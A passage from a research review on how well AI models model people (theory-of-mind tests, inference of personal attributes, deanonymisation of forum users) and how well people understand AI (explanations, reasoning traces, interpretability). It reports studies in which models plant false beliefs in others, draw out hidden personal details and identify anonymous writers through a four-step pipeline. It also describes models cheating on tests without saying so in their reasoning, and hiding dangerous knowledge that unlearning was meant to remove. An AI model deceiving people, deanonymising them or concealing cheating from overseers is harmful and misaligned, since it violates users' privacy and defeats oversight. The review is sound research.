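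Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a theory of mind. They expect the same of other models, but they tested only this one, which is now more than two years old. No people took the tests, so it is unclear how close to perfect a human would score. The settings may also differ more than the researchers intended. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a better film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps for a better fruit, and a sensible person might choose differently in the two cases.

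Research on the inner workings of models also suggests that they can pass false-belief tests without components specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied two fairly small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. One group of components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and another retrieved the answer. The first group responded to outdated photographs as well as to false beliefs. A photograph of a marble in a basket becomes outdated when someone moves the marble to a box, just as Sally's belief does.

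Models that pass these tests by detecting outdated information aren't cheating, and people may use a similar general skill. But a belief differs from an outdated photograph because the person who holds it may defend it, doubt it or change it for the sake of a friend. A model could therefore be good at detecting outdated information and still be bad at changing someone's mind. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs.

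Tests that use video instead of written stories show a related weakness. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), GPT-4o recognised people's intentions 85 per cent of the time but correctly answered only half the questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, showed a similar pattern. Choosing what to say to someone requires answering this kind of question, because it involves predicting what they would do after hearing each option.

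### From recognising beliefs to planting them

The tests described so far concern beliefs that already exist in a story. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task by requiring the model to give Sally a false belief. The model could move people and objects between rooms, put things in containers and change settings such as the temperature of a minibar. The characters went wherever the model sent them and believed whatever they had last seen. The model could not talk to them, whereas MindGames, an earlier planning test, was based on persuasion in conversation.

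In an example from the instructions for human participants, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, when it is actually at reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and only then move the laptop to reception. In harder tasks, one character had to have a true or false belief about another's belief, or the model had to achieve two or three such goals at once. Each of the 120 goals appeared in five settings (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception). Of the resulting 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief.

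The researchers also paid 40 people on Prolific, a website for online studies, to do 15 tasks each, so that each task was attempted by one person. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model and the human group completed.

| | Model version | True beliefs only | At least one false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 88 | 80 |
| People | – | 89 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 64 | 48 |
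| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 77 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 69 | 34 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 88 | Under 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 86 | 0 |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human group. It did better than people on tasks with false beliefs and about as well on tasks where every belief had to be true.

All the models, and the people, were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. Letting someone see the facts is enough to give them a true belief, but a false one also requires keeping later events out of their sight. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, because models may be better at honest influence than at deception. The scores in the table are less reassuring, because the difference was only eight points for GPT-5, whereas the two Haiku models were very good at creating true beliefs and almost incapable of creating false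 ones. Difficulty with false beliefs would have limited the older models' ability to deceive much more than it limits GPT-5's.

The study also shows that question-and-answer tests can be misleading. For every task, the team wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked the models who believed what. On the false-belief versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly 81 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 was far ahead of the other three when the models had to act. In 74 tasks, it created the right beliefs but failed the questions about them. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems that call for action.

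GPT-5's overall success rate varied more than people's across the five settings, even though the underlying goals were the same. The standard deviation between settings was almost 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and about 1 point for people. This could mean that GPT-5 relies more on the wording of a task and less on a general skill. But with 120 tasks in each setting, chance could produce differences of a few points, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that GPT-5 did better overall.

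The human standard is hard to interpret. Participants had to pass two practice tasks, which removed those who struggled most with the idea or the controls. They were also given pictures to drag around the screen, because people in a pilot had done surprisingly badly with the text that the models received. Both choices probably raised the human score. But the participants earned about £9 an hour for a task involving imaginary laptops, and people with more experience or a strong reason to deceive would probably do better.

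The task also removes much of what makes real people hard to influence. Olivia never refuses to leave the room, wonders why someone keeps moving her around, or asks a colleague where the laptop is. She forms beliefs by the same known rule as every other character. To influence a real person, the model would have to find out what they already believed and guess how they would interpret what they saw. The study also does not measure how often a model would choose to deceive someone, since the researchers set every goal. It shows that a 2025 model could plan several steps ahead to create a specified belief when the rules were simple and nobody resisted.

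### Opponents, partners and households

Games can test models against an opponent that reacts. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play a form of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents that differed in how deeply they reasoned about the other player's thinking. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent. As the opponents reasoned more deeply, people's scores fell and GPT-5's rose. In a second game, where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 and people earned about the same.

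The team tested the models between August and October 2025. People had only three or four seconds for each choice, while the models had no deadline and received a written record of previous rounds. The results are therefore better evidence of GPT-5's ability than of how people would do with time to think. Scores can also depend heavily on the instructions. GPT-4.1 earned far less than people in the employee game, but it matched them when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

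In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), models had to cooperate without communicating. Two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and try to pick the same one. Suppose a chef and a sailor see "oven", "anchor", "fish" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "fish" is sensible because it suits both. If only the chef knows the other's job, both should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, "time" is best because it has nothing to do with either job. The prompts always made clear who knew what.

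Rocca and colleagues tested fourteen models on a game designed so that they could not succeed by remembering familiar stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other thirteen models, which were smaller, chose correctly only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. A common error was treating private knowledge as shared. The study had no human players for comparison and ran only ten games for each combination of situation and prompt.

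Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newest models in situations closer to everyday life. In *LUDIUS*, models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control a simulated household robot that looks after residents over a simulated week. The 750 scored episodes cover fifteen social skills. In one episode, a man planning a surprise for his fiancée asks the robot to keep it secret. When she asks about it, the robot has to keep the secret without lying to her.

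In the results, published in November 2026, the models could usually recall what had happened but had more trouble with theory of mind, such as reasoning about what a particular resident had seen or heard. All the leading models did worst in the set of episodes about dealing with several people at once, especially when residents made competing requests. Some failures may have come from difficulty controlling the robot, and the residents were language models following a partial script, so the scores might differ with real people. Good memory may also be enough for many kinds of influence. For example, a robot can please someone by remembering which drink they asked for two days earlier, without reasoning about their beliefs.

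## What can a model work out about the person it is talking to?

The stories in these tests state most of what the characters see and want. Real users leave a lot unsaid, so a chatbot has to work it out from what they write. Suppose a phone company's chatbot offers a customer a more expensive contract. It might infer facts about her from her messages, such as that she is about 40 and lives in Leeds. It might predict how customers will respond as a group, for example that 60 per cent will accept the offer. Or it might predict what this customer will do, for example that she will refuse the offer today.

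There is strong evidence that language models can infer personal facts. They also predict the average responses of groups fairly well, at least in familiar situations. The evidence is much weaker that they can predict what one particular person will do next, an ability that is easy to confuse with the other two.

### Inferring facts from ordinary writing

A person who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers often use that manoeuvre. GPT-4 made this inference in an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight attributes of each user. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2 per cent. It did best on sex (98 per cent) and worst on income (63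 per cent).

The researchers had spent about 112 hours working out the same attributes themselves, and they estimated that the model was 240 times faster and cost a hundredth as much. But their own judgements served as the right answers, so the study measured how often GPT-4 agreed with careful people and could not have shown it doing better than them. They also left out attributes they were unsure about, and rated nearly three-quarters of their original labels at the two easiest levels of a five-point scale. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model could correctly guess 85 per cent of such facts about anyone.

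Later studies avoid the first problem by using synthetic conversations, where the researchers know the right answers. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred users' attributes more accurately than human annotators did. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested a model on 240 synthetic chats. The model inferred an average of nine attributes per chat and left more than half of the possible attributes blank. Its first guesses were right 76.5 per cent of the time. Invented users may express their age or job in more stereotyped ways than real people do, which would make these attributes easier to infer.

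Deleting the obvious clues from a text only partly protects the writer. When Staab's team used a commercial tool to remove place names and other identifying details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 per cent to about 55 per cent. A chatbot can also steer the conversation to draw out personal details. GPT-4, posing as a friendly companion, tried to learn the age, sex and location of simulated users who had been instructed not to reveal them. Its guesses were right 59 per cent of the time.

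People are bad at judging what a text reveals about its writer. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 Americans judged which attributes a model could infer from short texts, and did only a little better than chance. They then learned what the model could infer and tried to rewrite each text to hide it, which worked 28 per cent of the time. Their most common approach, paraphrasing, was the least effective. Replacing details with something more general or ambiguous worked better, and ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded more often than people's.

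### Putting a name to an anonymous writer

Enough small facts can identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The team removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them (67 per cent). It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The team estimates that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

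For a larger test, the researchers built a system to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A second model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar people end up with similar lists, and the system picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model compares these candidates and chooses one or none.
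4. A stronger model checks the choice and states its confidence, and the system makes no guess if the confidence is too low.

The system found 45 per cent of the people at a confidence threshold where 99 per cent of its matches were right. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as cities and employers, found 0.1 per cent.

People who link a forum account to their real name have little reason to hide other details, so these accounts are easier to identify than most anonymous ones. The system did much worse at matching Reddit users by their comments about films, finding only 2.8 per cent of them at the same 99 per cent setting. With a looser threshold, it found 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

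Anthropic had published interviews with scientists about their use of AI, partly redacted to keep their identities secret. The agent also tried to identify the scientists in 33 of these interviews and seems to have succeeded with nine, though the researchers could not confirm every match.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead started with a name and an employer and had an agent collect everything it could find. The targets were 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The table compares the agent, running on two models, with human experts.

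| | Facts found per person | Accuracy (%) | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93 | 21 |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92 | 5 |
| Human experts | 15 | 100 | 18 |

The agent cost under $3 per person. Its longer profiles contained about seven errors each, while the experts made none. Academics leave an unusually large public record, and the researchers chose them as a worst case.

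None of this requires an especially deep understanding of people. Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise. Until now, most people have been safe because investigators are expensive and nobody would pay one to look into them.

### Reading the model's picture of its user

In the studies so far, someone asked the model for its guesses. A model may also form estimates of its user when nobody asks, and researchers can look for them in its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a conversation. The usual tool is a *linear probe*. To build one for age, researchers collect conversations with users whose ages they know and record the activations, *h*, at some point in each. They then find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate, say, older users from younger ones:

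$$P(\text{older}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The function σ then turns the total into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new conversations, the activations contain information about age. The formula's simplicity matters because a more complicated probe might itself compute the user's age from raw traces of the text.

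A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, distinguishes probing from *causal intervention*, in which researchers change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. With a linear probe, they can do this by adding a multiple of a direction associated with the attribute to the activations:

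$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A positive α raises the estimate of the user's age that the rest of the network receives, and a negative α lowers it. If the model then recommends different holidays, that estimate was probably affecting its answers.

In a 2024 study by Chen, Wu and colleagues, a dashboard showed users a chatbot's estimates of them and let them change those estimates. The chatbot's answers changed accordingly. Users said the dashboard gave them a greater sense of control, and it helped them find biased answers.

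This is good evidence that a chatbot's user model can affect what it tells people. But the estimates covered only four broad attributes. A probe for age may partly detect something that goes along with age, such as a formal writing style, and changing what the probe detects could change the tone of the answers for that reason. A model could also know someone's approximate age and education without knowing what they believe or what would change their mind.

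### Personality and values

Models are much less accurate about personality than about age or location. Researchers usually measure personality with questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models rate people from a set of 555 interviews about recent experiences. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and people's own answers was 0.27, for the statement that the person "tends to be lazy", so the ratings accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in those answers. A model asked to repeat its ratings gave nearly the same ones for most traits, so consistency did not indicate accuracy.

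*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* found similar correlations, from 0.18 to 0.31, using Facebook posts. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got better results from video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever came to mind. The seven models they tested agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as established benchmarks do. The difference may come from the material, since people reveal more in a diary than in a post written for friends. Zhu's team also used a questionnaire with only two questions per trait, which limits how high the correlations could be. Neither result shows whether a model rates someone's personality more accurately than their friends do. *Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan news article about the work by Wright's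 team, notes that the researchers did not make that comparison.

*AI and My Values* tested whether a chatbot could learn people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days to Day, a chatbot instructed to act like a curious friend. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-question survey, and the researchers compared the resulting scores on 19 values, such as achievement and tradition, with the person's own.

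The scores matched exactly 30 per cent of the time and were within one point 64 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a six-point scale someone who always answered 4 would be within one point of any answer from 3 to 5. The overall correlation was moderate, about 0.58. Some of that correlation may reflect values that most people in this young group shared, which a model could guess without reading anyone's chats.

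The model made some errors by treating silence as indifference. One participant cared about his country's security but had never mentioned it to Day, so the model rated it 2 out of 6, while he had rated it 5. After reading the model's explanation that he didn't really think about the subject, he began to agree. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the chart from their own survey to the model's. Yet 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. People could therefore trust a chatbot that seems perceptive more than its accuracy justifies.

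### Predicting groups

Predicting how a group will respond is easier in one respect, because individual differences partly cancel out. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were better than most individual people at predicting how answers to different questions correlate. But the median prediction of academic experts was better than that of the language models on most measures.

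Models can also forecast the results of experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large tests. In the first, Cui and colleagues had models simulate the participants in 156 published experiments, and the best result reproduced 81 per cent of the main effects. But where the human studies had found no effect, the models still found one in up to 83 per cent of cases. The 81 per cent is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a model that predicts an effect for nearly every intervention will catch most of the real ones. In the second test, Hewitt and colleagues used 70 survey experiments. Predicted effect sizes correlated with the real ones in both tests, at about 0.5 in the first and 0.85 in the second, but the models overestimated the sizes.

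The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues released in 2025. They took Llama 3.1, an open language model, and trained it further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Their main measure of its accuracy was

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(c_i)$$

where *p(c)* is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. Giving that choice a probability of 80 per cent adds 0.22 to the sum, and giving it 50 per cent, as a coin toss would between two options, adds 0.69. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, and it also did well on some new tasks. Binz and colleagues concluded that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

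Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested that claim with 30 descriptions of good and bad behaviour. They changed a few words in each to give it a very different meaning. For example, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". Centaur's moral ratings correlated with those of human participants at 0.99 on the original descriptions and 0.61 on the altered ones.

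The changes barely affected GPT-4o-mini's ratings. It rated the shave −3.8 on a scale from −4 to 4, almost the same as the shaming, while people rated the shave 0.5. Centaur's ratings moved more, by 1.25 points on average, but people's moved by 2.2. Centaur did about as well as the ordinary Llama model, so its extra training doesn't seem to have helped here.

This is convincing evidence against the claim about "any experiment", but it doesn't show that Centaur is useless. Thirty items is a small sample, and some were bizarre (one involved closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito). People's average ratings of the altered items were also closer together, which tends to lower a correlation. A persuader could still do well with a model that works only in familiar situations, since most sales calls resemble earlier ones.

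Critics also object that simulated people are too alike. Schröder and colleagues cite several studies in which models matched people's average answers but not their diversity. In one study, ChatGPT's personas of podcast creators lacked the real creators' clear-cut opinions. Someone planning a campaign with such a simulation might miss the minority who would react angrily.

Training data contamination is a problem here too, since many classic experiments and their results are online. This could explain why the models did so well on the original moral descriptions, which came from published studies. It is unlikely to explain everything, because Hewitt's team also tested the model on unpublished experiments that it could not have seen, and the forecasts were still accurate.

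Other objections concern whether models like Centaur can explain the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur lacks the limits of human cognition, so it can behave in ways no person would, and that it's unclear how to extract a psychological theory from it. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue mathematically that no feasible method can learn, from observations alone, to respond like a human to every possible input. Both objections matter a great deal to psychologists but less for the modelling gap, because someone who wants to exploit people needs useful predictions in particular situations, with or without a theory.

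### Predicting one person

Accurate predictions about a group may give little information about its members. If 60 per cent of people support a policy, a model can predict that figure exactly without being able to identify the supporters. A model that predicts support from everyone will be right about 60 per cent of individuals but will overestimate total support by 40 percentage points.

Some of the best evidence about individuals comes from *digital twins*, simulations that use a large amount of information about one real person. Park and colleagues built them from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 people and had them answer a standard social survey. The twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a twin with this score would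 get 68 per cent right. Hullman and colleagues report that Toubia and colleagues used a similar method and reached 88 per cent for behavioural economics experiments.

These results are better than the personality studies would suggest, but some of the accuracy probably comes from questions that most people answer the same way. The twins also used far more information than a chatbot usually has after a few conversations. The tests used surveys and experiments with fixed options, whereas someone deciding whether to sign a contract can ask for time, call a relative or change the subject.

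Centaur also made predictions about individuals, using a person's earlier choices in an experiment to predict their next one. This is more like predicting what an app's user will click on than how they will respond to a new argument. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) mentions recent systems that monitor what people do on their devices to predict their next actions and goals. Such predictions may improve quickly, because the system gets almost immediate feedback on whether they were right.

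Even if a model can work out facts about a listener, those facts may not make its messages more persuasive. But an operator with millions of users may not need to predict what any one of them will do. Knowing what most people do was enough for the adversary in the go/no-go task.

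## How well can people predict and understand AI systems?

The modelling gap also depends on how well people predict AI. Someone who lets a chatbot fill in a tax return usually has to guess from a few earlier conversations whether it will get the return right. The company that built the chatbot can test it on ten thousand tax returns, count the mistakes and examine its internal computations. Ordinary users predict AI rather badly, even when it gives explanations for its output. Developers are much better at predicting what a model usually does, but they can't rule out that it will occasionally do something harmful.

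### Guessing what a model can do

People often judge a chatbot as they would a new colleague, by seeing how it handles one task and inferring how it would handle others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this pattern the *human generalisation function*. In the paper's survey, each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

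For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. That is sensible when the questions have little in common, but people also drew wrong conclusions. Those who saw Llama-2 70B, an open model, calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, and it then got the arithmetic wrong. The model also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but answered incorrectly when asked who had clearly done wrong, someone who stabbed a man or someone who took away his own son's games.

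Such mistakes matter more when a wrong answer is costly. To measure this, Vafa and his co-authors scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, using

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *b* is a person's confidence that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The weight α sets how bad it is to trust a wrong answer compared with doubting a right one. A person should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). If both mistakes are equally bad, α is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent. For medical advice, α might be 99, which gives a threshold of 99 per cent. The table shows scores for three of the eight models, scaled so that a perfect match would score 1.

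| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50 per cent threshold and the worst at 99 per cent. This is probably because it got more of the example questions right, and each success raised people's expectations for other questions, including those it would get wrong.

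The reversal is small, and chance may explain some of it, since it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores at the 99 per cent threshold also suggest that people had little idea where either GPT-4 or Alpaca, a much weaker model, would fail. These scores depend almost entirely on the questions that each model got wrong, and they imply that people would have been a little over 60 per cent confident in either model on those questions.

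A more capable model can also, in principle, give its users more wrong answers. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers from it. If the same user sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem and trusts it with all mathematics, they will get wrong answers to single-variable problems.

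The survey is limited because people saw only one example answer from an unnamed model, while a regular user sees hundreds from a model they know. The researchers also estimated people's confidence for the scores in the table, using BERT, a small language model they had trained on the survey. Current models also get far more of these questions right, which leaves fewer failures to predict. The remaining failures may be harder to predict, because users have had less practice at spotting them.

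BERT, a small model, learned to predict how people will misjudge larger ones. In each test pair, seeing a model's answer had changed people's expectations on one question but not on the other. BERT identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4, with only ten examples to learn from, did so 64 per cent of the time. A company could use such predictions to warn users about likely mistakes, or to find out where users would trust its product too much.

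### Human expectations applied to machines

These errors make sense if people expect an AI system's abilities to fit together as a person's do. Anyone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly add, but a language model may be good at one and bad at the other. Psychologists use the term *anthropomorphism* for the habit of attributing human qualities to other things.

People attribute some human mental abilities to AI but not others. Most participants in the study of the chatbot Day finished convinced that AI can understand human values. But *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports pilot studies in which people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. A user might therefore feel that a chatbot understands them and still see no point in arguing with it.

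Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, ran experiments to see how this belief affects persuasion. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot, and others thought they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to argue against the participant's view.

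Participants who thought they were talking to AI openly disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they make less effort with a partner whose mind seems fixed. But arguing also helps people resist persuasion, because they have to think of reasons for what they already believe.

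Three variations on the experiment support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when participants heard that it could be persuaded, when they were given the goal of persuading it, and when they received only a one-way message. The last result suggests that the advantage didn't come simply from people trusting AI more, since that should have made its message more convincing whether or not they could reply.

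Other studies have found mixed effects when people know they are dealing with AI. In a study by Tormala and Lu (described in Stanford, 2025), people were more open to opposing messages they believed came from AI, because they considered it better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (PsyPost) reports that conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people knew they were talking to AI. In the debates studied in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), people who knew or suspected AI was involved were more critical of the arguments.

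The topic may explain some of the disagreement. There is no right answer about when to exercise, and few people would mind being wrong about it. People watching a debate are already looking for weak arguments, and they may look harder if they suspect AI wrote them.

Tomaino's result still matters because the same kind of model, with the same instructions, wrote the replies in both conditions. The model was more successful when presented as an "AI" because of what people believed about it, not because it modeled them any better. An inaccurate idea of AI can therefore make someone easier to influence, even by a system that has no information about them. The risk is greater when the chatbot gives false information, which people often fail to notice.

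### Explanations and written reasoning

Users who can't predict what a model will do can ask it for an explanation. A good explanation should improve the model's *simulatability*, meaning how well an observer can predict its output on a new input. Suppose a model's explanation for why dolphins swim is that all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it correctly answers that they don't, its explanation has misled the user about how it answers questions.

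Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested GPT-4 Turbo's explanations on news summaries and on medical questions from the public. They proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a summary or some medical advice and explained how it had done so.
2. It broke the explanation into separate points and wrote new inputs to which they should also apply, such as a question from another patient with the same symptoms.
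3. It then answered the new inputs.
4. Human annotators checked that each new input really fitted the explanation, and counted how many of the expected points appeared in the new answer.

For news, 81 to 89 per cent of the expected points appeared, compared with only 51 to 59 per cent for medical advice. Suppose the model tells someone with a blocked nose that it recommends an allergy test and a nasal spray because of their symptoms. On these figures, another person with the same symptoms would get only about half of that advice. The news result is also less impressive than it looks, because anyone could predict without an explanation that a summary would mention the main event.

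When the researchers put the original explanation into the prompt for the new input, the model followed it perfectly. So the explanation described a method that the model could use, but often did not use unless the prompt included the explanation.

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer. A faithful explanation can still have low simulatability if it is incomplete. For example, the second patient might be twenty years older, which could be a good reason for different advice even if the first explanation was true. But a true explanation that leaves out something important may be no more useful for predicting the model than a false one.

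Developers can also check the written thinking of reasoning models for signs of trouble. For example, a summary of Claude's reasoning showed that the model had mistaken the story about Adu's flower for a standard false-belief task, so a reader could have predicted the wrong answer. Written reasoning is probably most useful on problems that a model can't solve without writing out intermediate steps. On easier problems, the model may settle on an answer for reasons that never appear in the text. In the study by Limpijankit and colleagues, explanations written before the answer were no better a guide than those written afterwards.

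Training can make written reasoning less reliable. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating on a test. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. The penalty encourages both equally, and the resulting text might look the same. This concern is practical because Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report by the company.

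### What researchers can see inside a model

Researchers who don't trust what a model writes can study how it works inside. This field is called *interpretability*, and the probes that found a chatbot's estimate of its user's age are one example. Researchers also study individual *neurons*, the small units that activate in response to particular patterns and affect what the network does next.

For years, understanding a network by studying its neurons seemed hopeless because many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, a researcher can learn very little from looking at a single neuron.

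In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. He also found that a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions often developed from one another. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

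Cammarata examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting positive and negative activation separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, by its most generous measure. The new figures depend on how strictly one defines a single job, and he calls his conclusion a working hypothesis.

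Anthropic's research also suggests this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) summarises a companion study which found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Other researchers think Cammarata's essay encourages too much optimism. According to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. These claims are compatible with Cammarata's figures, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce a decision.

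The number of neurons in AI systems makes them harder to predict and understand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as predictable and sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model. The researcher tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needed to predict the next piece of text almost as well as it did with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many in total. If this trend continues, models as a whole may become harder to follow even if each neuron is easy to describe.

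Interpretability has already revealed things that testing a model's behaviour would miss. Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Anyone who only asked these models questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, and might have been unprepared if it came back.

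Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given extra training, but researchers had planted those behaviours, so the auditor was certain to have something to find. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At present, looking inside a model is better for investigating a specific suspicion than for forecasting everything the model might do.

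### Experiments that nobody could run on a person

There is a good argument that people can model AI systems better than AI systems can model people. Researchers can give the same request to many copies of a model, change one word to see how the answer changes, or alter the model's internal activity and try again, all without the model retaining anything from earlier trials. A salesperson can't find out how a customer would have reacted to a different opening line, because the customer has already heard the first one. The nearest equivalent is to try different lines on many similar people, or on a simulation of them.

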